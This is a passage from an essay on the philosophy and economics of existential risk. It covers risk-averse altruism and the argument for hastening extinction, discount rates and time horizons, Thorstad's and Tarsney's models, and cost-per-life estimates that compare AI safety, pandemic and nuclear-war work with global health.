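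### The risk-averse altruist

An agent can accept extinction without expecting a bad future. Michael Da Silva argues that extinction is bad, on the best accounts, because potential welfare is lost, and that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for this loss. Pettigrew concludes that altruists who think the future will be good on average, and who do not favour the present, may have a reason to hasten extinction if they dislike risk.

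He begins with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems perfectly rational to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits this choice. When there are two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

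worse outcome + *R*(chance of the better outcome) × (better − worse),

where *R* is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *R* leaves the chance unchanged, the result is the ordinary average. An agent who dislikes risk has an *R* that shrinks the chance, for example by squaring it. An even chance then counts as a quarter, so the second reserve is worth only 25 species to Sheila.

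Now let a good future be worth 100, a bad future −100 and an empty one 0. Suppose that if civilisation survives, the future has a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 30 per cent chance of being bad. The average is 40, so an altruist who is neutral about risk prefers survival. For an altruist who squares the chance, survival is worth

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

and she prefers the empty future. At 71 per cent she would prefer survival.

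A donor can only change the odds of survival, so an altruist who ranks certain extinction highest may still want to make survival more likely. Suppose civilisation already had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, with the same split between good and bad futures. The altruist who squares the chance would want to raise it to 100 per cent, because her valuation would rise from about −7 to −2.

Pettigrew's own figures avoid this complication by making both extremes very unlikely. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022), a later version of the paper, gives a long happy future one chance in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one a chance in ten million. Most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre or shorter futures. Suppose that *R* raises each chance to the power 1.5, as in the earlier version's calculations, so that Sheila values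 an even chance of 100 species at about 35. The happy future then gets a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in seven million. The miserable future therefore counts for almost five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely, and the calculation favours a gift to a charity that quietly hastened extinction over a gift to one that worked for a happy future. This result depends heavily on the guessed probabilities. If the miserable future were a third as likely as Pettigrew supposes, the same calculation would favour survival.

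One reply is that disliking risk in this way is irrational. Buchak (2020) recalls in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that Pettigrew once thought only people who maximise ordinary expected utility are rational. He now defends Buchak's theory against an objection that involves a second birdwatching trip. On this trip, Sheila can either see 49 new species for certain or take a gamble in which she sees 100 in exactly the case where she sees none from the first gamble. If she chooses the certain option on both trips, she sees 98 species, but taking both gambles would guarantee her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will plan for them together and take both gambles.

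Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should make risk-averse choices when those choices could harm others. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury. She cannot consult them, and he thinks she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains this case, that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. They also show that it is hard to defer to people whose existence depends on the choice. In their example, a woman can have one child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up to dislike risk. The second is certain to be fairly satisfied, and will grow up to like risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude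 to risk favours having had the other. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* makes a related objection, that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes in ordinary cases and works when a choice affects who will exist.

I find Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's more practical reply the most convincing of these. An altruist who fears a miserable future can try to make it less likely without making extinction more likely, for instance by opposing permanent totalitarianism. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of a bad future, suppose that she can reduce that chance by 10 percentage points. If the good future becomes 10 points more likely instead, survival is worth 28 to her, and if the empty one does, it is worth 13. The first is better whatever her attitude to risk, provided that it is equally feasible. Trying to hasten extinction might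 also bring about the miserable future she fears, since Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would ever agree to stop having children, and any such attempt would therefore probably involve violence.

Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to conclude. According to his earlier paper, Buchak used the same theory in a 2019 lecture to argue that people choosing between present health and averting extinction ought to avert extinction. Pettigrew's argument also applies only to agents for whom some outcome is worse than an empty planet. The founder is not such an agent, since a crowded planet without her library is no worse for her goal than an empty one. She therefore has a reason to protect civilisation however much she dislikes risk.

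### Removed, weakened or reversed

The formula *d* × (*p* − *q*) sorts most of these agents. The reason disappears if *p* equals *q*, or if the agent cannot change the odds of survival, so that *d* is zero. It weakens as *q* approaches *p*, and reverses if *q* is higher than *p*. Pettigrew's altruist needs separate treatment because she has more than one outcome to weigh.

| Agent | Premise denied | Effect on the reason |
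|---|---|---|
| A novelist who has burned his letters | 1 | Removes it |
| A pacifist who only honours peace | 3 | Removes it |
| Anyone who can do nothing about the odds | None | Removes it |
| Someone content with non-human mathematicians | 2 | Weakens it |
| A conservationist who wants wolves | 2 | May reverse it, if the wolves would survive |
| A negative utilitarian | 2 | May reverse it, for extinction only |
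| An altruist who dislikes risk | 3 | May reverse it, if misery is likely enough |
| An agent that can replace civilisation | 2 | Removes it, or reverses it if they compete |

An agent can gain or lose a reason to protect civilisation without any change in its goals. A negative utilitarian gains one if they come to believe that a crueller civilisation would replace ours, and an artificial agent loses one when it learns to run its own power stations.

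## How do the time horizon and the discount rate change the strength of the reason?

The founder wants her library to lend books for a thousand years, while a trustee with a ten-year term may care only about the next ten. Both need civilisation, but the founder seems to have more at stake. The size of the difference depends on how quickly her concern fades with time and how likely civilisation is to end anyway.

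### Adding up the years

Suppose that each year civilisation provides the same amount, *v*, of whatever the agent wants, and that the agent cares equally about each of the next *T* years and not at all about later ones. The future is then worth *v* × *T* to the agent. A gift that raises civilisation's chance of surviving a present danger by *d* is worth *d* × *v* × *T*.

An agent with pure time preference gives each later year less weight. If her concern shrinks at a rate *r*, a year that lies *t* years ahead counts e^(−*rt*) as much as this one. At 3 per cent, next year counts for 97 per cent as much as this year, and a year a century from now for 5 per cent. Danger has the same mathematical effect. At a constant hazard rate *h*, civilisation has a chance of e^(−*ht*) of still existing after *t* years. Multiplying the two weights and adding up the years gives

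value of the future = *v* × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)) / (*r* + *h*),

which becomes *v* × *T* again when *r* and *h* are both zero. The table gives the result in years' worth of *v*.

| Horizon in years | *r* = 0, *h* = 0 | *r* = 3%, *h* = 0 | *r* = 0, *h* = 0.1% | *r* = 3%, *h* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.6 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.9 | 48.8 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 31.7 | 95.2 | 30.8 |
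| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33.3 | 632 | 32.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 33.3 | 1,000 | 32.3 |

For an agent who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, the total value at stake can never exceed about 33 years' worth (1/0.03), and 95 per cent of that comes from the first century. Extending the horizon from a century to a million years adds less than two years' worth. For a perfectly patient agent in a safe world, the same extension multiplies the total by ten thousand. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year makes almost no difference to the first agent's total, but it reduces the patient agent's from a million years' worth to a thousand.

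Greaves and colleagues consider a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids. They cite an estimate that it could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. They assume humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. The system would then save one future life for every $400. With the same number of people per century but a discount rate of 3 per cent, the future contains the equivalent of only 3.3 billion lives, and saving one costs about $12 million. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and no pure time preference, saving one costs $400,000.

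Discounting does not affect a choice between two gifts whose benefits arrive at the same times. Sprinklers and an asteroid survey would both help the founder's library in its later centuries, so if she cares less about those centuries, both gifts lose value in the same proportion. Discounting matters when the alternative brings benefits soon, as a bigger reading room would for today's borrowers.

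The formula also assumes that the agent gets something every year. A man who buries a time capsule for people to open on a set date gets everything on that date or nothing. At 3 per cent, a capsule due in a century counts for 5 per cent as much as one that people open today, and a capsule due in a thousand years for about a ten-trillionth. A longer horizon therefore weakens his reason to protect civilisation, even if he is perfectly patient, as long as there is some hazard. The table applies to the founder if she values every year of lending, but if she only wants the library to be open in its thousandth year, she is in the same position as the man with the capsule.

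### When later years are worth more

Civilisation might provide more of what the agent wants over time. If the yearly amount grows at a rate *g*, then *r* + *h* − *g* replaces *r* + *h* in the formula. With pure time preference of 3 per cent, no hazard and growth of 2 per cent, the limit rises from 33 years' worth to 100. If growth equals *r* + *h*, every year counts equally and the full horizon matters again. If growth is faster, the last years before the horizon matter most.

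Growth of this kind would have to continue for the whole horizon, which is hard to believe when the horizon is long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from today's world income of about $12,000 per person and lets it grow at 2.1 per cent a year. Within 11,000 years it would pass 10^100 dollars per person, far more dollars than there are atoms in the observable universe. He adds that wealth is a poor guide to welfare, since someone a million times richer than another person is not a million times better off.

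The growth rate that matters is that of the thing the agent cares about, and some goals hardly grow at all. For example, a library that is open every day of the year cannot be open more often in a richer world, though it could lend more books. This growth rate also affects how much delay in technological progress the agent should accept for a little more safety. Bostrom has proposed an exchange rate between the two.

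### Should anyone care less about later years?

Economists routinely apply discount rates of several per cent a year to climate damage and public investment. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) describe two main ways of choosing such a rate, based on either market prices or ethics. Interest rates show how people trade money now against money later, but they reflect more than pure time preference. People also expect to be richer in future, and an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

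A standard formula, named after the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, keeps these apart:

discount rate on consumption = *r* + *η* × growth in consumption per person,

where *η* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a government should discount money at 3 per cent even if *r* is zero. That rate is wrong for goals other than money. As Greaves and colleagues point out, joy and sadness do not lose their importance as people get richer. An agent who wants there to be less pain therefore cannot justify discounting later pain by pointing to interest rates.

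Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later, and attributed the practice to a weak imagination. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argues that remoteness in time is morally neutral but tends to correlate with things that do matter. For example, later effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer. He recommends allowing for each of these directly, because the correlation doesn't always hold. A store of nuclear waste may be more likely to leak in ten thousand years, when its canisters have corroded, than next year. A discount rate used to account for uncertainty would wrongly treat the later leak as less likely.

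Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. It seems clear that one should save the two, but at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year they would together count for only about 13 per cent as much as the one. Over longer periods, discounting gives absurd results. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. Even at 1 per cent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as about 800 million deaths today.

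One argument for discounting later lives is that if most voters care more about the present, perhaps governments should too. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Cowen and Parfit reply that this is not an ethical argument, because the people who would lose are future generations, who can't vote. Another argument is that a society that didn't discount the future at all might have to save most of its income for its descendants, which seems too much to ask. But that could be because there are limits to what one generation must give up for another, even if later lives matter just as much.

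The best case for pure time preference appeals to partiality. A mother may put her own child ahead of a stranger, and a generation might likewise put its children ahead of remote descendants. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers agree so widely on a zero rate because they neglect reasons that depend on the agent's own relationships. (Delta is the usual symbol for the rate of pure time preference, here called *r*.) Mogensen also discusses an objection of Parfit's, that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A man may spend more on his daughter's birthday than on a stranger's, but he may not bury poison in the stranger's garden rather than his own.

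Partiality also seems to support a discount that eventually levels off. People care less about strangers than about their families, but few would say that a stranger counts for a trillionth as much. Suppose that an agent's concern falls by 3 per cent a year until it reaches 1 per cent of its original level, which takes about 150 years, and then stays there. With no hazard, the next million years are worth about 10,000 undiscounted years to her, compared with 33 at a constant 3 per cent rate. A long horizon can therefore matter a great deal even to someone who strongly prefers her own generation.

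Most of these arguments concern what people owe one another, but an agent's goal may not involve anyone's welfare. If the founder cares less about the library's later centuries, then on a desire-based theory of reasons she has less reason to protect them. Ramsey's remark about imagination might still apply to her. If she cares little about the year 2900 only because she can't picture it, thinking harder about who will be reading there might make her care more.

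### The Stern Review's allowance for extinction

A perfectly patient agent should still discount for the chance that nobody will be around. The best-known example is the *Stern Review*, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on climate change. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds but used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for human extinction. Critics often treated this as a very low rate of impatience, which it would be, but it is rather high as an annual risk of extinction, since it implies almost a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out within a century.

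The rate gives the future a finite value. In the table, a patient agent with this hazard has at most a thousand years' worth of value at stake, thirty times as much as an impatient one. This helps explain why Stern called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions, while the economist William Nordhaus, who discounted future consumption more steeply, wanted governments to tighten controls gradually.

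But a fixed rate also assumes that the danger will never lessen. At 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another ten thousand years. That is a very confident prediction, given that farming is already that old. Suppose instead that an agent sees a 90 per cent chance of a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance of one a hundred times lower. She should give humanity about a 9 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. If she is patient and has no fixed horizon, the future is worth 10,900 years to her (90 per cent of 1,000 plus 10 per cent of 100,000), and most of that value comes from the lower hazard, which she thinks unlikely.

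### Does a more dangerous world give a stronger reason?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher chance of catastrophe does not mean that a patient agent who wants the future to contain as much value as possible should work harder to prevent one.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, *V*, and the same risk of extinction, *x*. Civilisation produces a century's value only if it survives that century. The expected value of the whole future is then

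*V* × [(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)³ + …] = *V* × (1 − *x*)/*x*.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *x*. Survival secures this century's value, *V*, together with a future worth *V* × (1 − *x*)/*x*, which add up to *V*/*x*. The gain is therefore

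*f* × *x* × *V*/*x* = *f* × *V*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk removes more of it, but survival leads to a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one. If we instead compare cuts of equal size, the work is less valuable when the starting risk is higher. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth fifty years if the risk starts at 0.2 per cent, but only six months if it starts at 20 per cent.

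Other changes to the model also add little to the value of reducing risk, so long as the risk stays high. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5 present centuries, compared with nearly 50,000 for a tenth of a 0.2 per cent risk. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which nobody knows how to do, would be worth about 0.56 present centuries if the risk is 20 per cent.

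A century of everything that civilisation provides is still worth a great deal. For the art lover, who wants people to go on making art, removing 1 per cent of this century's risk would be worth a year of all the world's art. But Thorstad denies that the value is astronomical, meaning so large that even a tiny cut in risk beats any ordinary good work. In his model, removing a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting a few families out of poverty may be worth more.

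### The reply that the danger will pass

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the risk stays constant. Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

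Thorstad adds this to his model. The risk is *x* a century for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level. A fraction *f* off this century's risk is then worth

*f* × *V* × [1 − (1 − *x*)^*N*] + *f* × *x* × (1 − *x*)^(*N* − 1) × (value of the safe future).

The first part, the gain during the dangerous period, is always less than *f* centuries. If *x* is 20 per cent and the danger lasts two centuries, it is 0.36 × *f* centuries. In the second part, (1 − *x*)^(*N* − 1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when *x* is 20 per cent.

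| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, how safe the world later becomes makes almost no difference, because humanity will very probably die out first. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second should try to enjoy the time he has left.

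Nobody has shown that the danger will be short-lived. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would reduce the risk, or by how much. Uniting all nations would remove one reason for neglecting safety, which is that each country bears only part of the loss. But for a country with more than 5 per cent of the world's people, this would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

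Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear a catastrophe expect it to come from new technology. He also objects that real governments will not spend as sensibly as those in the model. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total risk at one in six. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of one agent able to manage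 the risks.

These objections cast doubt on a quick end to the danger, but the reply holds even if the chance of one is modest. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01 per cent, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the agent were certain that the risk would never fall. Thorstad's low figure therefore depends on confidence that the risk won't fall. The possibility that it falls would contribute less to the total than the possibility that it doesn't only if the probability of a fall were below about one in 1,600.

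### Does the effect of an act last?

A patient agent in a fairly safe world may still have a short horizon in practice if her actions stop making a difference. Tarsney (2022) examines this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and the challenge is that people may be unable to predict how to improve it. In studies of political and economic forecasting, even experts sometimes did little better than chance, and their accuracy fell as they looked further ahead.

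The effects of extinction are easier to foresee because extinction is a very stable state. If the founder helps to prevent it, she can expect the difference she makes to last a long time.

But the world will not stay different for ever. Suppose that her gift prevents a war in 2050 that would have killed everyone, and that a plague kills everyone in 2300. Civilisation then lasts 250 years longer because of her gift. The difference could also end if another intelligent species would have evolved after the war and built its own civilisation, since from then on the world would have had a civilisation either way. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "nullifying", because after the first of them it no longer matters what the founder did. If nullifying events occur at a constant rate, the chance that her gift still makes a difference shrinks by the same fraction every year, so their rate works exactly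 like a discount rate and takes the place of *h* in the formula.

If a collapse leaves survivors, their recovery is also a nullifying event. If they would have rebuilt within three centuries, preventing the collapse makes a difference for about three centuries, and a million-year horizon adds little to the reason to prevent it. Tarsney also expects the effects of reforming institutions and values to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, since later people can undo a reform or might have made it anyway.

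He thinks the trouble is ignorance more than weakness. A person with ordinary powers who knew the exact chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them follow it. Real people cannot tell which of their actions would have lasting effects.

To see how much this matters, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. He takes spending it on public health in poor countries to be worth 10,000 years of healthy life. For spending it on existential safety, he makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so the money raises the chance of survival by two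 in a hundred trillion.

If people never leave the solar system and remain about as numerous as they are now, the gift to safety does more good only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 80 million years on average. This condition is very hard to meet, because another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner than that. A more hopeful guess is that $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion and that each future year is worth a hundred times as much as a year today. In that case, the gift to safety does more good even if a nullifying event happens about every 170 years.

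Settling other stars changes the result even on the pessimistic assumptions about the gift. Tarsney supposes that people begin to spread in all directions about a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million of them. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so the future is worth far more if it lasts. Safety is now worth more than the health programme if nullifying events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If they happen once in 100,000 years, it is worth about 33,000 times as much. Even then, nearly all of the benefit comes within the next million years or so, because a constant rate of nullifying events eventually outweighs cubic growth. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

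Tarsney doesn't claim to know the rate of nullifying events, and uncertainty about it favours safety for the same reason as uncertainty about the hazard did. If there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars, and then one in a thousand that nullifying events will come less than once in a million years, safety is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme on his other pessimistic assumptions. But that result depends on a one-in-a-million chance that the future is of the right kind, multiplied by an already tiny chance that the gift makes any difference. Philosophers call basing decisions on such small chances of enormous benefits fanaticism, and many people doubt that anyone should do it. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives his challenge for those who maximise expected value, but may depend on either this tolerance for tiny chances or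 more hopeful assumptions. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten million, and people were more likely than not to settle the stars and live there safely, the case would depend far less on chances that a cautious person might ignore.

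## Is there a case for existential safety if only the next few decades count?

An agent who counts only people now alive, or only her own lifetime, gains nothing from safe later centuries or settled stars. Her reason to prevent a catastrophe has to come from what it would do to people in the next few decades. That could still be a strong reason, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, most of whom have decades left to live. (Bostrom argues that some of them might otherwise live for far longer than that.)

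### What should a government pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023, revised 2025) apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take most of their risk estimates from Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, so an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

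Their recommended measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

US agencies put a dollar value on saving a life by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure and about $7 million as its lowest. At $7 million a life, the package's benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent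 a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even counting only them. These figures are cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is hard to check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is only about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, but if the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half of it. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer, because it can draw on a disaster that has happened. By one estimate,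 COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gets a similar result for a purely selfish person. In his model she divides her income between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction ten years away. The risk starts at 1 per cent. Spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. If she values her life at $10 million, it is best for her to spend 15.8 per cent of her income on safety every year for the decade. At a starting risk of 0.5 per cent the share falls to 8.3 per cent, and below about 0.25 per cent it falls to zero, because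 a dollar of spending then removes too little risk to make up for the lost consumption.

But Jones's selfish person chooses for everyone. The $400 billion package costs about $1,200 per American and gives each of them nearly $2,000 worth of safety. If one woman paid her $1,200 and nobody else did, her own risk of death would fall by less than two in a trillion, which is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her. So she has a good reason to want the government to buy the package, but almost no selfish reason to donate towards it. Shulman and Thornley recognise this problem and hope that people who care about others will do the campaigning.

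### Are the risks that high?

Ord published his estimates in 2020, and later ones are broadly similar, though few of them measure the same thing. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 per cent. These estimates deserve some suspicion, because researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of the same question.

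Ord's 10 per cent figure for AI is also based on only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, whereas researchers in a 2022 survey expected an even chance by 2059. Timing matters a great deal to an agent with a short horizon. A 10 per cent risk comes to about 1 per cent a decade if it is spread evenly over a century, but about 3.5 per cent a decade if it all falls within the next thirty years. In the second case, most of the people it threatens are already alive.

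Shulman and Thornley report that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 11 per cent chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070. At the same yearly rate, the chance over a century would be about 23 per cent, far above Ord's 5 per cent. But the forecast counts any war in which three countries each explode ten bombs outside their own territory, and such a war might kill far fewer than five billion people. The website's forecasts also imply a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by a tenth or more by 2100. Ord's 3 per cent is for a much worse outcome, a pandemic that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

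So the newer figures give no reason to think that 17 per cent is too high, but they don't confirm it either, because no disaster on this scale has ever happened and every estimate is partly guesswork.

### Does the long view change what anyone should do?

If the risks are this high, the case for reducing them may not depend on the distant future. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, points out that most projects to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars concern the next 10 to 30 years, and that a disaster in that time might kill "you and everyone you know". He thinks a thoughtful person with a short horizon will nearly always reach the same practical conclusions as a longtermist. He allows some exceptions, such as work to make the economy grow by an extra 0.01 per cent a year, where the benefits become large only over centuries.

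Alexander has to invent a strange choice to make longtermists and people with a short horizon disagree about a disaster. Someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a person with a short horizon, while a longtermist much prefers the chance to prevent the war. Real donors don't face that choice, but they can give to health charities instead of funding safety. Alexander reckons that a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He expects $30 million spent on safety to lower the risk by much more than one in a million.

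The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubts that this is obvious. He was suspicious of an argument that implied people should do the same work whether or not they care about future generations, so he estimated the cost of several ways of saving a life, counting only people alive now.

| Cause | Cost per life saved | Main assumption |
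|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | About ten times as effective as global health |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 | About $2.4 billion removes a hundredth of a 3% risk |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | Estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell |

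On these figures, AI safety saves lives for a twelfth of what global health charities spend, which seems to favour Alexander. But Lifland warns that many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and concludes that the causes are roughly equal. The animal figure is for the equivalent of a human life, so it depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. Counting only creatures now alive would exclude most of the benefit to animals, because farming reforms mainly help hens that have not yet hatched.

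The pandemic row shows how uncertain the numbers are. Lifland starts from a paper that estimates a cost of $250 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk, or about $104,000 a life. The paper calls its estimate conservative, so he divides it by 100. He intends to assume the same cost for reducing the risk of nuclear war, but he uses $25 billion, which is a tenth of the paper's figure and ten times the figure implied by his pandemic row. With the pandemic row's figure, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 a life and rank first in the table. He also combines a 40 per cent chance of any nuclear war with the death toll of a full-scale one. If the chance of a full-scale war is Ord's 5 per cent, the cost rises again to about $1,000 a life.

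Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a more pessimistic estimate. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died at once they would lose 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century and supposes that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth. One year's spending then lowers that year's risk by one in a million and saves about 250,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 per year of life. When he varies the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the cost ranges from $1,500 to $26,000 and averages $9,200. That compares well with what rich countries spend on healthcare at the margin, but badly with the best global health charities, which pay $75 per year of life if $4,500 saves a child who lives another sixty years.

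Lewis adds that the work loses value over time for someone who counts only people alive today. If she spends the billion in ten years, some of those people will have died, the rest will have fewer years left, and anyone born in the meantime won't count. Lifland's table leaves this out, so it makes safety look cheaper than it is. A person-affecting view that also counts people who will exist whatever we do extends further into the future. On that view, a bomb with a thousand-year timer wrongs whoever is there when it goes off. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and which children they have, so few of the people alive in the next century would exist regardless of what we do now.

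All these estimates become comparable if we work out what each implies about the cost of lowering the risk by one in a million.

| Estimate | Cost of lowering the risk by one in a million |
|---|---|
| Lifland, AI safety | $3 million |
| Lifland, pandemics | $8 million |
| Alexander's point of equality with health charities | $30 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, if the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $80 million |
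| Shulman and Thornley, if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $400 million |
| The paper behind Lifland's pandemic figure | $830 million |
| Lewis | $1 billion |

A donor who cares only about people now alive should give to safety if this cost is well below $30 million, and buy bed nets if it is well above. Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of more than 300, and nobody has measured it. The package that looked so attractive for the US government is too expensive for this donor, because the government will pay millions of dollars to save an American, while a donor can save a child abroad for a few thousand. Lifland makes this point against relying on the government's test, arguing that a donor should compare safety with the best way of helping anybody, anywhere.

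The cost is also likely to rise as donors use up the cheapest opportunities. One reader of Lifland's post guessed that after tens of billions of dollars, further donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. That would raise the figure for AI safety from $3 million to between $30 million and $300 million. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly replied to Alexander that any agreement between the long and short views is fragile and could disappear as more money arrives or the evidence changes.

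Caring about future people would make the choice much less sensitive to the cost. If an agent thinks that all future generations together matter a hundred times as much as the present one, the break-even point rises from $30 million to $3 billion, above every estimate in the table. Alexander may be right that a short horizon is enough to make the risks worth taking seriously, but Lifland has the better case that it is not enough to rank them first.

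### Would the present lose its point?

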